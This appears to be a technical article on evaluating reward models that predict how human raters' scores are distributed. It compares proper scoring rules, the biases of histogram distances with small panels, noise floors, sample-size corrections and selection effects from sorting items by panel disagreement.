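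All three rules rank the four forecasts in the same order. The squared error of the mean is identical for all four because they have the same mean, and the absolute error of the median is 1.80 for each. An evaluation that reduces each distribution to its mean before scoring it would therefore rate a model that predicts the split in ratings no higher than one that puts all its probability on a rating nobody gives.

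The perfect forecast still scores 0.98 on the RPS, but would score 0 on a response that everyone rates 4. A test set with more disagreement gives every model a worse score, so scores are comparable only between models tested on the same ratings.

An improper score can reverse the ranking of forecasts. One example is the squared error of the mean plus the predicted variance, the penalty that made the predicted spread of one version of URM collapse. The four forecasts receive penalties of 6.8, 5.4, 4.2 and 3.4, so the true distribution ranks worst and the forecast that is certain of a 2 ranks best. Gneiting and Raftery discuss this quantity as the predictive model choice criterion and show that a forecaster minimizes it by predicting a single number.

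### Scores that test only the mean or the variance

The squared error between a forecast's mean and the observed rating is a proper scoring rule. No forecast can score better on average than the true distribution, because the expected squared error is smallest at the true mean. But any other distribution with that mean scores equally well, so the rule isn't strictly proper. Checking whether the most probable rating occurred has the same weakness. If 60% of people give a 4 and 40% give a 0, a forecast with those probabilities and a forecast of 100% for 4 are both right 60% of the time.

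The Dawid–Sebastiani score tests the mean μ and the variance σ² together:

DS = ln σ² + (y − μ)² / σ²

Pic, Dombry and colleagues (2024), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation*, note that this score is proper but not strictly proper, because a forecast needs only the right mean and variance to get the best expected score. It does separate the four forecasts in the table, whose variances are 3.4, 2, 0.8 and 0. But a forecast of 0.425, 0, 0.15, 0, 0.425 also has a mean of 2 and a variance of 3.4, so it gets the same expected score as the true distribution, even though it puts 15% on a mark that nobody gives and 0% on two marks that together get a fifth of the ratings.

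The variance cannot be tested alone because, according to Pic and colleagues, no proper scoring rule gives its best expected score to exactly the forecasts with the right variance. For example, a rule that treats (y − μ)² as the observed variance and penalizes its squared distance from the predicted σ² can favor a wrong forecast. Suppose 80% of people give a response 0 and 20% give it 4. The true mean is 0.8 and the true variance is 2.56, and a forecast with these values has an expected penalty of 14.7. A forecast with mean 2 and variance 4 gets both values wrong but has a penalty of zero, because 0 and 4 are both two points from 2.

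Partial scores still help diagnose what is wrong with a model. A lower squared error means that the predicted mean has improved, whereas a lower RPS could come from a change in almost any part of the distribution. Partial scores should accompany a strictly proper rule, not replace it.

### What each rule penalizes

The RPS and the Brier score have the same underlying structure, as Hilfiker, Brack and Sterchi (2026), in *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs*, explain. Both come from the expression

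E d(J, i) − ½ E d(J, J′)

where J and J′ are independent draws from the forecast, i is the actual rating, and d is a distance between ratings. If d is the number of marks between them, the result is the RPS. If d is 1 for any two different marks, the result is half the Brier score.

The first term penalizes probability far from the rating, and the second reduces that penalty according to the forecast's spread. In the four-forecast example, a draw from the true distribution is on average 1.96 marks from a random person's rating, compared with 1.80 for the forecast that is certain of 2. The second term subtracts 0.98 for the true distribution's spread and nothing for the certain forecast, so the true distribution has the better (lower) score, 0.98 against 1.80.

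The Brier score ignores the order of the ratings, so it can't distinguish a near miss from a bad one. *A Market for Trading Forecasts* (2022) gives an example in which wind power output is divided into five intervals and falls in the middle one. Two forecasters both give the middle interval 60%. The first puts the other 40% on the neighbouring intervals, and the second puts it on the two extremes. If each splits the 40% evenly, both get a Brier score of 0.24, but the ranked probability score (RPS) is 0.08 for the first and 0.16 for the second.

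The log score also ignores distance, and its penalty grows without limit as the probability given to the chosen mark approaches zero. If a model gives 1% to the mark that someone chooses, its log score is 4.6, and if it gives 0.01%, the score is 9.2. Suppose 98% of people rate a response 4 and 2% find it offensive and rate it 0. If a model predicts 0.01% instead of 2% for the lowest mark, its expected log score nearly doubles, from 0.098 to 0.184, while its expected RPS rises by only 2%, from 0.078 to 0.080. An evaluator who relied on the RPS would hardly notice that the model had missed the offended minority.

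This difference can be interpreted in terms of decisions. Suppose a company withholds a response whenever the predicted chance of a 0 exceeds some threshold, which depends on how bad it is to offend a user compared with withholding an answer. Gneiting and Raftery describe Mark Schervish's result that a proper score for a yes/no event amounts to a weighted total of the losses from such decisions over all thresholds. The Brier score weights every threshold c equally. The log score weights it by 1/(c(1 − c)), so a threshold of 1% counts about 25 times as much as one of 50%. The RPS, a sum of yes/no Brier scores, also weights thresholds equally.

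The log score's sensitivity is also its main drawback. If a model gives zero probability to even one mark that then occurs, its average score becomes infinite. Models that output samples often produce zeros by accident. For example, a mark with a true probability of 5% gets none of 32 draws about one time in five. The usual remedy is to mix each forecast with a small share of the uniform one. With five possible marks, a 1% share gives every mark at least 0.2%, which caps the penalty at 6.2. The evaluator should choose this share before the test and use it for every model.

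Differences in the log score are easy to interpret as probability ratios. In the example, the true distribution scores 0.416 better than the uniform forecast, and e^0.416 is about 1.5. A model that predicts the true distribution therefore assigns, on geometric average, about 1.5 times as much probability to the ratings that occur as the uniform forecast does.

### Whether distance should count

Statisticians have debated sensitivity to distance mainly in the context of football. In 2012, Anthony Constantinou and Norman Fenton proposed that forecasters use the RPS because match results have an order, with a home win closer to a draw than to an away win. They supported this with five invented matches. In the most contentious, which the home side wins, one forecast gives 57% to a home win, 33% to a draw and 10% to an away win, while another gives 60%, 20% and 20%. Constantinou and Fenton prefer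 the first forecast, and the RPS gives it the better score (0.195 against 0.200, where lower is better), although the second gave more probability to the home win. The RPS has since become standard in the field, and *Pre-game paired-comparison modeling of professional League of Legends map outcomes* (2026) describes it as the conventional score for ordered sporting outcomes.

Wheatcroft (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, replies that one result can't show which forecast was better. If the true chances were 60%, 20% and 20%, the second forecast was perfect, whoever won. A scoring rule should pick out the better forecaster reliably over many matches. Wheatcroft tested this by simulation, using bookmakers' odds on 39,343 real matches as a pool of realistic probabilities. In each simulated match, a perfect forecaster gave the probabilities that generated the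 result, and a rival gave a similar set from the pool. The log score identified the perfect forecaster most often. The Brier score beat the RPS when the two sets of probabilities were very close, and these two rules did about equally well when the sets were further apart.

Another of the invented matches helps to explain this. Both forecasts give a home win 60%, but one gives a draw 25% and an away win 15%, and the other reverses these. A home win is no evidence for either forecast, and the log and Brier scores rate them equally when it happens. The RPS favours the forecast with more probability on the draw, because a draw is closer to a home win than an away win is. Home wins therefore add noise to comparisons that use the RPS. If each forecast is the true one half the time, the RPS needs about 60% more matches than the log score to identify the perfect forecaster with the same confidence.

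This drawback matters for reward models, but it isn't decisive. Wheatcroft's simulations always include a perfect forecaster, and he leaves the choice between imperfect forecasters to future work. Reward models are all imperfect, so the evaluator also has to decide which errors matter more. Suppose everyone rates a response 4. Model A predicts a 50% chance of 4 and a 50% chance of 0, while Model B predicts a 40% chance of 4 and a 60% chance of 3.

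| Model | RPS | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: half on 4, half on 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| B: 40% on 4, 60% on 3 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.92 |

The Brier and log scores rank A above B because A gave more probability to the exact mark. But A wrongly predicts that half the readers will hate the response, while B slightly underestimates how much they like it. A developer who trained a chatbot on these predictions would be better off with B. Distance matters less in betting than on a rating scale, because someone who bets on a draw loses the stake whichever side wins. *Inducing Honest Reporting Without Observing Outcomes* (2013) uses the RPS for ratings, rewarding peer reviewers for reviews close to those of their colleagues.

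*Performance Metrics for Probabilistic Ordinal Classifiers* (Galdran, 2023) recommends the RPS for grading medical images on ordered scales, such as photographs of the retina in five stages of diabetic eye disease. As Galdran removed the test images with the worst scores, agreement between the remaining predictions and the true grades improved faster with the RPS than with the Brier or log score. This support is weaker than it seems, because the measure of agreement also penalized distant errors more heavily, which gave a distance-sensitive score an advantage.

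Galdran also criticizes the RPS for favouring symmetric forecasts. If the middle of three grades is correct, a forecast of 0.30, 0.40, 0.30 gets a better RPS than one of 0.45, 0.50, 0.05, even though the second gives the correct grade more probability. But this criticism again relies on a single outcome. If 0.45, 0.50, 0.05 are the true chances, that forecast has the best expected RPS. Galdran's proposed replacement adds up the absolute cumulative errors and squares the total, which makes the score improper. In the four-forecast example, the true distribution gets an expected score of 3.85 before scaling, and a forecast that is certain of 2 gets a better one, 3.40.

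A more serious concern is that the RPS penalty grows linearly with distance, which implies that the categories are equally spaced (*Model Criticism of Bayesian Networks with Latent Variables*, 2013). Raters may see a much bigger difference between 0 and 1 than between 3 and 4, especially if 0 means harmful and 1 merely useless. The evaluator can multiply each term of the sum by a positive weight, and the score stays strictly proper because only the correct cumulative probability minimises each term's expected penalty. A company that worries most about zeros might give the first term three times the weight of the others. The evaluator should set the weights before anyone sees the results, since a developer could otherwise choose weights that favour a particular model.

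### Models that output quantiles

A quantile model such as Dorka's QRM can be scored without first turning its output into probabilities. If z is the predicted quantile at level α and y is the rating, the quantile loss is

α(y − z) if y ≥ z, and (1 − α)(z − y) if y < z

Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2024), in *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning*, trace the quantile loss to work by Roger Koenker and Gilbert Bassett in 1978. At a level of 90%, a rating one point above the predicted quantile gives a loss of 0.9, and a rating one point below it gives a loss of 0.1. The average loss is therefore lowest when about nine ratings fall below the predicted quantile for every one above it. At 50%, the loss is half the absolute error.

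Averaging the loss over all levels and doubling it gives the CRPS. With QRM's 19 levels, spaced 0.05 apart, dividing the sum of the losses by ten approximates it closely. For the true distribution in the four-forecast example, the expected losses add up to 9.8, which gives 0.98, the same as the RPS.

The quantile loss at a fixed set of levels is proper but not strictly proper, because many distributions share the same 19 quantiles. These quantiles can miss minorities smaller than 5%, so an evaluator who cares about such minorities should ask the developer for a 1% quantile or use a model that predicts a probability for each possible rating.

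### Several attributes at once

People often rate a response on several attributes, and their ratings may be related. Suppose half of them give a response 4 for both helpfulness and tone, and the other half give it 0 for both. A model that predicts a 50/50 split between 0 and 4 on each attribute gets a perfect score on both, even if it also predicts that the people who give 4 for tone will give 0 for helpfulness.

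Gneiting and Raftery introduced the energy score for such cases. It extends the CRPS to a list of ratings:

ES(F, y) = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖

where y holds one person's ratings on all attributes, X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast, and ‖·‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance. In the example, the true joint distribution has an expected energy score of 1.41. Treating the two attributes as independent gives 1.71, and expecting opposite marks gives 2.59. The test works only if the same person rated every attribute.

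The energy score is strictly proper, but it is often weak at detecting errors in the dependence between attributes. Pic and colleagues cite studies in which it responded more to errors in the mean than to errors in the variance or dependence, and distinguished between forecasts less well as the number of dimensions grew. This is a concern for the diffusion reward model of Wang and colleagues, which has 19 attributes. The variogram score targets dependence more directly by comparing the predicted and observed differences between pairs of attributes, but it misses errors that shift every attribute by the same amount.

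If a developer will combine the attributes into one reward, the evaluator can test that reward instead. Pic and colleagues prove that a proper rule stays proper when the same transformation is applied to the forecast and the outcome. The evaluator computes the weighted sum of each person's ratings, derives the model's predicted distribution of that sum, and uses the CRPS to score the prediction against the observed sums. The result covers only the chosen weights, but these are the weights the developer will use.

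### Why proper rules can disagree about imperfect models

A proper scoring rule gives the true distribution the best expected score, but how it ranks two wrong forecasts depends on how it measures their distance from the truth. In the four-forecast example, the forecast of 0.425, 0, 0.15, 0, 0.425 has an expected RPS of 0.99 and a Brier score of 0.70, both better than the uniform forecast's 1.08 and 0.80, because it gets the main split right. But its expected log score is infinite, the worst possible, because a fifth of ratings fall on marks to which it assigned zero probability.

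The rule used to train a model can also affect its ranking. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, explain that if a model can't represent the true distribution, different proper rules lead to different compromises. Training on the CRPS tends to produce narrower distributions than maximum likelihood, which minimizes the log score. A model trained on quantile loss may therefore have an advantage under the RPS, and a model trained by maximum likelihood may have one under the log score. The effect isn't always large. Schulz and Lerch (2021), in *Machine learning methods for postprocessing ensemble forecasts of wind gusts*, got similar results from CRPS and maximum likelihood training for one of their models. Scoring with two rules shows whether a model's lead depends on the choice of rule.

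### Which rules to use

For ordered ratings, the RPS is the best primary score. It is strictly proper, penalizes near misses less than distant ones, and stays finite when a model assigns zero probability to a rating that someone gave. The log score is a good secondary score because it heavily penalizes models that miss a minority of raters, an error the RPS barely penalizes.

| Model output | Primary score | Secondary score |
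|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for ordered marks | RPS | Log score |
| Probabilities for unordered categories, including preference splits | Brier score | Log score |
| Mean and variance | RPS after conversion to marks | Log score after conversion |
| Quantiles | Average quantile loss | RPS after conversion |
| Samples | RPS after rounding to marks | Log score with smoothing |
| Any distribution, for ratings on a continuous slider | CRPS | Quantile loss at low and high levels |
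| Joint distribution over several attributes | Energy score | RPS for each attribute |

To compare models with different kinds of output, the evaluator should convert each output to probabilities for the marks and score it with the RPS. Conversion can change the result. A Gaussian with the correct mean and variance for the four-forecast example has an expected CRPS of 1.10, worse than the uniform forecast's 1.08. After conversion, it puts about a fifth of its probability on each mark and also scores 1.08.

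Another reason the log score requires conversion is that it rewards a continuous density for having very narrow, tall spikes at the whole marks, where all the ratings fall. Gneiting and Raftery report that this problem arose in a 2005 forecasting competition. It disappears when the model has to give probabilities for the marks themselves.

Scores computed from samples also need a correction. A model that outputs 32 draws from exactly the right distribution has an expected RPS of 1.01 in the example instead of 0.98, because the draws don't match the distribution perfectly. If P̂ₖ is the share of m draws at or below mark k, subtracting P̂ₖ(1 − P̂ₖ)/(m − 1) at each step removes this increase on average. The corrected score estimates how good the underlying distribution is. If a developer will use the 32 draws as they are, the uncorrected score is the relevant one.

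DPRM, Li and colleagues' model, doesn't fit neatly into the table because its six categories of helpfulness and harm form a grid rather than a line. The Brier score works but ignores the grid. Hilfiker and colleagues offer a strictly proper alternative, the Resistance score, which treats the categories as points in a network and defines the distance between two points as the electrical resistance between them if every link were a resistor. For marks on a single line, it reduces to the RPS.

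The evaluator must apply the chosen rule to all the ratings in the test set. If a model's predictions of offence are scored only where someone gave a 0, predicting 0 every time gets the best score. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) demonstrates this problem with a simulation in which one forecaster knows the true distribution and another always adds 2.5 to the correct mean. Over all cases, the first has a mean squared error of 0.67 and the second 6.96. Over the highest 5% of outcomes, the errors are 2.12 and 1.61, so the biased forecaster scores better. To focus on offence, the evaluator can use only the first step of the RPS, which tests the predicted chance of a 0 on every response, including those that offended nobody.

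## Scoring against a small panel of raters

A proper scoring rule compares a forecast with one rating at a time. Many researchers instead turn a panel's ratings into a histogram and measure how far the forecast is from it, as Wang and colleagues do for their diffusion reward model. With only three to five raters, some common distances give a wrong forecast a better score than the true one.

Suppose 30% of people would find a response offensive, and five people rate it. The offended share of the panel can only be 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%, so it never equals the true 30%. The table shows the average distance between each of three forecasts and the panel's share.

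| Forecast | Expected absolute gap | Expected squared gap |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.167 | 0.052 |
| 30% (the truth) | 0.173 | 0.042 |
| 40% | 0.179 | 0.052 |

The average absolute gap is smallest for a forecast of 20%, the median share across panels. The median is 20% because 53% of five-person panels contain at most one offended person. The average squared gap is smallest when the forecast equals the mean share across panels, which is always the true share.

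With a single rater, a forecast of zero has an expected absolute gap of 0.30, while a forecast of the true 30% has an expected gap of 0.42. The best forecast under Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far two distributions are from their average, is less extreme but still too low, at about 18%. With the squared gap, the best forecast is the true 30%.

The problem is worst for small minorities. When more than half of all panels contain nobody from the minority, a forecast of zero gives the smallest absolute gap on average, so a model could improve its score by predicting that the minority does not exist. This applies to any minority smaller than about 21% with three raters, 16% with four and 13% with five.

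### Which distances are safe

Thorarinsdottir, Gneiting and Gissibl (2013), in *Using proper divergence functions to evaluate climate models*, give a condition that rules out this problem. Let hₖ be the histogram of k independent ratings from the true distribution q. A distance d is k-proper if

E d(q, hₖ) ≤ E d(p, hₖ) for every p and q

In other words, no forecast p is closer on average to the panel's histogram than the true distribution is. They prove that any distance derived from a proper scoring rule meets this condition for every panel size. The derivation subtracts the histogram's score against itself from the forecast's score:

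d(p, h) = S(p, h) − S(h, h)

Here S(p, h) is the forecast's average score over the panel's individual ratings. The second term doesn't depend on the forecast, so ranking models by the distance gives the same order as ranking them by S(p, h).

| Scoring rule | Distance from the histogram |
|---|---|
| Brier score | Σⱼ (pⱼ − hⱼ)² |
| Log score | Σⱼ hⱼ ln(hⱼ / pⱼ), the KL divergence |
| RPS | Σₖ (Pₖ − Hₖ)², with cumulative shares |

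The KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues print the formula with the two swapped, but that version is infinite whenever the forecast gives some probability to a rating that no one on the panel chose.

Wasserstein distance generally fails the condition. It is the average number of marks that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, which on a rating scale equals Σₖ |Pₖ − Hₖ|. The RPS distance is the same sum with squared differences instead of absolute ones. In Thorarinsdottir and colleagues' counterexample, the outcome is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. With one observation, the expected Wasserstein distance is 1/3 for the true distribution but only 1/4 for a forecast that is certain of 0.5. In simulations with k observations, a forecast concentrated on k evenly spaced points scored better than the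 true distribution for every k up to 25.

When the panel is small, a wrong forecast can score better than the true distribution. Suppose 12% of people would give a response 0 and the rest would give it 4. With five raters, the true distribution has an expected Wasserstein distance of 0.51 from the panel's ratings, while a forecast that everyone will give a 4 has an expected distance of 0.48.

The Hellinger and Kolmogorov–Smirnov distances can also favor a wrong forecast over the true one. If the true share is 25%, for example, a forecast of 10% has a smaller expected Hellinger distance than a forecast of 25% with panels of one, two, five, six or ten raters. Taking the square root of a distance for each item before averaging creates the same problem, even for a distance that otherwise avoids it. With two categories, for example, the square root of the Brier distance is a multiple of the absolute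 gap between the forecast and the panel's share.

All these distances favour the true distribution once the panel is large enough, a property that Thorarinsdottir and colleagues call asymptotic propriety. They still advise against relying on it, because it is hard to know whether a given panel is large enough.

### The distances used in LeWiDi-2025

LeWiDi-2025, a competition to predict how annotators disagree, received submissions from 15 teams. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes its four datasets and the distance chosen for each. Manhattan distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and observed shares.

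| Dataset | What people judged | Raters per item | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MP | Whether a reply is ironic | About 5 on average | Manhattan |
| VEN | Whether one sentence follows from another | 4 | Manhattan |
| Par | How close two questions are in meaning, from −5 to 5 | 4 | Wasserstein |
| CSC | How sarcastic a response is, from 1 to 6 | 4–6 | Wasserstein |

The organizers replaced cross-entropy, which earlier editions used, because Rizzi and colleagues had criticized it in 2024 for behaving counterintuitively. A forecast that matches the histogram exactly still gets a cross-entropy above zero if the raters disagree, whereas its Manhattan and Wasserstein distances are zero. Leonardelli and colleagues also found these distances intuitive in practice, and Wasserstein distance takes into account the order of the marks. With panels as large as the 123 raters in DICES-350, the bias would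 hardly matter.

But distances derived from proper scores have the same advantages. KL divergence ranks models in the same order as cross-entropy and is zero for an exact match. The RPS distance is also zero for an exact match, takes the order of the ratings into account and is measured in rating points. Large panels would be a good defence, but most of LeWiDi's panels were small.

A different defence applies to VEN and Par, where the same four people labelled every item in both the training and the test data. If we treat these four as the whole population, their histogram is the true distribution rather than a sample, and a system that correctly predicts each person's answer gets a perfect score under any distance. But a system that can't predict the answers with certainty still does best on Manhattan distance by predicting the median share for each rating rather than the average.

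The bias is big enough to affect close contests. Manhattan distance counts both categories of a yes/no question, so in the 30% example the forecast of 20% scores 0.011 better than the true distribution. The top three scores on MP were 0.422, 0.428 and 0.439. PromotionGo, which scored 0.428 and tied for first, was trained on absolute error to match the competition's metric, and this trains a model to predict medians. Its developers also added training data and averaged several models, so the effect of this choice on its rank is unclear.

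The three best systems overall predicted each annotator's answer and derived the distribution from those predictions. If each prediction is a single label, every share in the distribution is a multiple of one annotator's share of the vote, and scoring by absolute distance favours those values. The systems may well deserve their ranking, since they had learned a lot about individual annotators and the leaders on MP were far ahead of the 0.518 scored by a baseline that gave every item the same distribution. Scoring the same submissions with squared distances would show whether the ranking changes.

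### The noise floor

Even a k-proper distance is usually above zero for a perfect forecast, because the panel is a sample. For the Brier distance, the size of this remainder is easy to derive. If a mark has a true share of qⱼ, its share hⱼ among n independent raters has mean qⱼ and variance qⱼ(1 − qⱼ)/n. The expected squared gap is therefore

E(pⱼ − hⱼ)² = (pⱼ − qⱼ)² + qⱼ(1 − qⱼ)/n

The true shares add up to 1, so summing over the marks gives

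E Σⱼ (pⱼ − hⱼ)² = Σⱼ (pⱼ − qⱼ)² + (1 − Σⱼ qⱼ²)/n

The last term is the noise floor. In the 30% example, it is (1 − 0.09 − 0.49)/5 = 0.084. For the RPS distance, the floor is the sum of Qₖ(1 − Qₖ)/n over the steps of the scale, where Qₖ is the true cumulative share up to step k.

| True distribution | Floor with 3 raters | With 5 raters | With 100 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees | 0 | 0 | 0 |
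| 80/20 split | 0.107 | 0.064 | 0.003 |
| 50/50 split | 0.167 | 0.100 | 0.005 |
| Even across five marks | 0.267 | 0.160 | 0.008 |

The floor is the same for every model tested on the same panels, so it can't change their ranking, but it matters when comparing scores from different panels. Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, tested a model on EPIC, a set of texts that men and women had labelled as ironic or not. The model's Brier distance was 0.283 from the men's labels and 0.318 from the women's. This gap doesn't necessarily mean that the model represents women less well, because, as Bisharat and colleagues point out, a group with fewer or more varied labels has a higher floor. If 30% of each group found a text ironic, and three men and two women labelled it, a perfect forecast would score 0.14 for the men and 0.21 for the women.

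The true shares are unknown, so the evaluator has to estimate the floor from the histograms. Putting the observed shares straight into the formula gives too low a figure, because small panels make people look more unanimous than they are. On average, 1 − Σⱼ hⱼ² is only (n − 1)/n of its true value. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects this:

estimated floor = (1 − Σⱼ hⱼ²)/(n − 1)

Subtracting this estimate from the observed distance gives an unbiased estimate of the model's squared distance from the true distribution. The result can be negative for a single response, so only its average over many responses is useful. The method needs at least two raters per response.

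The correction matters in Bisharat and colleagues' main experiment, which used 9,553 Instagram comments, each rated by five people for the severity of cyberbullying. The uncorrected formula gave a noise floor of 0.069, and using n − 1 raises it to about 0.086. The floor should be higher still, because they discarded "not cyberbullying" labels, which left some comments with only three or four ratings. Their best model scored 0.136 after recalibration, so the model's own errors account for about 0.05 or less of that score, compared with 0.067 under the original floor.

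The log score also has a noise floor, but it is harder to estimate. The floor is the expected KL divergence between the histogram and a perfect forecast, which equals the average amount by which the histogram's entropy understates the true entropy. Inoshita (2026) notes in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* that this shortfall is around one bit with three raters and five to ten plausible labels. Unlike the floor for the Brier distance, it has no simple exact correction. For a set of online comments labelled with seven emotion classes by about three people each, different estimators put the lowest achievable error rate anywhere from 26% to 39%, so the same classifier could look close to the limit or have a lot of room to improve. An evaluator who wants to measure how close a model is to the limit should therefore use the Brier or RPS distance.

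### Held-out raters

If a model was trained on the same ratings used to test it, it can match the panel's histogram, including its sampling noise, and score below the noise floor without predicting the wider population's ratings any better. Testing on new responses avoids this problem. If there are too few of them, the evaluator can instead withhold some raters' ratings from training and test against those.

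Bisharat and colleagues removed one label per comment before training and calibration, then scored their models against it, so memorizing the remaining labels wouldn't reveal the hidden one. Inoshita split each item's annotators into two groups. One was used to estimate how predictable the labels were, which limits how well a classifier can score, and the other to score the classifier. If the same group were used for both, the same chance disagreements would affect the limit and the score.

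Held-out raters also make comparisons between models and people fairer. A median is less noisy than one person's rating and therefore easier to agree with, so a model scored against the median has an advantage over people scored against each other. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed studies that used language models to judge software. In one, nine students rated the readability of 124 pieces of code. The students' agreement with each other was 0.23 on Krippendorff's alpha, while a language model's agreement with their median rating was 0.28. Comparing each student with the median of the other eight raised the students' agreement to 0.40. The model's score was lower than this, but the difference was not statistically significant with so few pieces of code.

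Using four raters' histogram to forecast the fifth rater's answer would give a similar human benchmark for distributional models, but a weak one. In the 30% example, the true distribution has an expected Brier score of 0.42 against the fifth rater, while the four raters' histogram has 0.525 because its sampling noise raises the score by a quarter. A model that predicted 50% would score 0.50 and beat the histogram, despite being wrong by 20 percentage points. Beating a small panel's histogram shows only that the model's error is smaller than the panel's sampling noise.

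### Models that output samples

Sampling noise can also come from the model. Ferro, Richardson and Weigel (2008), in *On the effect of ensemble size*, worked out its effect on weather forecasts made from several computer runs, and the same algebra applies to a reward model that outputs draws. Let Fₖ be the probability that a draw is at or below mark k. With m independent draws, the observed share has variance Fₖ(1 − Fₖ)/m, so the expected RPS rises by

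Σₖ Fₖ(1 − Fₖ)/m

This penalty depends on the forecast, so unlike noise in the panel, it can change the order of the models. In the four-forecast example, 40% of people rate the response 0 and another 40% rate it 4. The true distribution has an expected RPS of 0.98, but a model that represents it with eight draws scores 1.10, which is worse than the 1.08 of a uniform forecast.

A developer could lower the penalty by making the draws less varied than people's ratings. Ferro, in *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts*, gives an example in which an event has a true probability of 25%. Under the ordinary Brier score, the best strategy is to draw the event with a probability of 0% if the model gives two draws, 17% if it gives four and 21% if it gives eight. The general formula, for a true probability q, is

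best sampling probability = (2mq − 1) / (2(m − 1))

or zero if this is negative. For the 32 draws that Wang and colleagues use by default, a true 25% becomes 24%, which is a small distortion. A true 2% becomes 0.5%, so three quarters of a small offended minority would vanish.

Ferro calls a score fair if its expected value is best when the draws come from the true distribution. The RPS becomes fair with the correction already described for scores computed from samples. This correction needs at least two draws, because one draw says nothing about the spread. Ferro and colleagues also show how to compare a model that gives m draws with one that gives M. Subtracting

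(M − m) / (M(m − 1)) × Σₖ F̂ₖ(1 − F̂ₖ)

from the first model's RPS, where F̂ₖ is the observed share of its draws at or below mark k, estimates what it would have scored with M draws.

*Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods that minimize an (un)fair score* (2026) warns that the corrected CRPS is fair only if the draws are independent. An evaluator should therefore check whether the developer has filtered the draws or adjusted them as a group, for example to remove near-duplicates.

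*Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (2014) studies the log score of a normal curve fitted to the draws. Without a correction, this score favours draws that are too spread out, the opposite of the uncorrected CRPS, which favours draws that are too close together. The paper's correction is exact only if the draws are normally distributed, whereas the fair CRPS works for any distribution.

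According to *Ensemble forecasts*, the software library scoringrules leaves out the correction by default because decision-makers usually have only the draws to work with.

### Sorting responses by how much the panel disagreed

Evaluators often sort responses by the panel's ratings to compare how well a model does on responses that people agree about and on those that divide them. Sorting this way can make a perfect model look badly wrong.

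Suppose every response in a test set splits the population 80/20, and the model predicts 80/20 every time. Five-person panels will still differ by chance. For each kind of panel, the last column of the table shows the average share of raters who chose the answer favoured by 80% of the population.

| Panel | Share of panels | Brier distance of the true forecast | Average share for the 80% answer |
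|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 33% | 0.08 | 99.9% |
| 4–1 | 42% | 0.01 | 79% |
| 3–2 | 26% | 0.13 | 56% |

Every response has the same distribution, so sorting the panels by how much their raters agreed separates them only by luck. The sorting makes the model appear too cautious on the unanimous panels, where it predicted 80% and nearly everyone agreed, and overconfident on the 3–2 panels, but it is neither. A rival that always predicts 100/0 would have a distance of almost zero on the unanimous panels and beat the perfect model there, but over all the panels it scores 0.144, against 0.064 for the perfect model.

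Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. It also arises when an evaluator scores predictions of offence only where someone gave a 0. They describe how economists who had predicted the 2008 financial crisis gained a reputation for superior foresight afterwards. More generally, if an evaluator multiplies a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome, the best forecast becomes the true distribution multiplied by that weight and rescaled, instead of the true distribution itself. Keeping only certain outcomes is the same as giving the others a weight of zero. The problem is worst where outcomes are hard to predict. With 100 raters per response, a panel's split would be a good guide to the true distribution and sorting by it would do little harm, but with five raters the split is largely due to chance.

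Bisharat and colleagues sorted their cyberbullying comments this way. Their models had Brier distances of 0.32 to 0.34 on unanimous comments, the worst of any group, and 0.06 to 0.07 on comments that split the panel 3–2, the best. They concluded that a model trained on label distributions "under-commits exactly where the annotators were certain". They also concluded that this shows the benefit of calibration, since sharpening the predictions helped most on the unanimous comments.

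A perfect model can produce much the same pattern. If every comment truly split people 60/40 between two levels of severity, a correct forecast would have an average distance of 0.37 on unanimous panels, 0.13 on 4–1 panels and 0.03 on 3–2 panels. Only 9% of panels would be unanimous, compared with 4% in the real data. Sharpening the perfect model's forecasts would also improve its results on unanimous panels but make its overall score worse.

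The real comments surely vary more than this. Some are explicit threats that almost anyone would call severe, and a model that gave those only a 60% chance of that label would be underconfident. But scores grouped by how the panel split can't distinguish such a model from one whose probabilities were accurate and whose raters happened to agree.

He and colleagues tested for this kind of selection effect. On code summaries that all three human raters scored differently, GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the median rating was above 0.4, while the raters' agreement with each other was close to zero. The researchers then put a human rater in the model's place and counted a summary as contested when the other two raters disagreed. The human's lead was 0.48 on summaries of Java code and 0.39 on Python, compared with 0.26 and 0.30 for GPT-4-turbo under the same conditions. Selecting summaries that the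 raters disagreed about was enough to make any outside judge look better than the raters.

One remedy is to let some raters sort the items and others score them. He and colleagues did this with commit messages, the notes programmers attach to code changes, with six raters per message. On contested messages, GPT-4 led the raters by 0.24 in the usual comparison of how well a message explained the reason for a change. The lead shrank to 0.06 against held-out raters and to 0.03 when separate groups of three sorted and scored the messages.

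Splitting the panel removes the shared luck, but it can still be unfair to a model that has less information than the raters. For example, two kinds of comment may look the same to the model, one on which everyone agrees and one on which people split 60/40. If the two are equally common, the model's best forecast is 80% for the majority answer. But among comments on which three sorting raters all agree, an average of 91% of the other raters will choose the majority answer, because most of these comments are of the first kind. Learning to tell the two kinds apart would improve the model's forecasts, but making all of them sharper would be a mistake.

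Sorting responses by something known before anyone rates them, such as their topic or the forecast itself, is safer. Lerch and colleagues show that sorting by the forecast does not penalize an honest forecaster. An evaluator can therefore test whether a model is too cautious by checking its calibration on responses with similar forecasts.

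## Checking calibration

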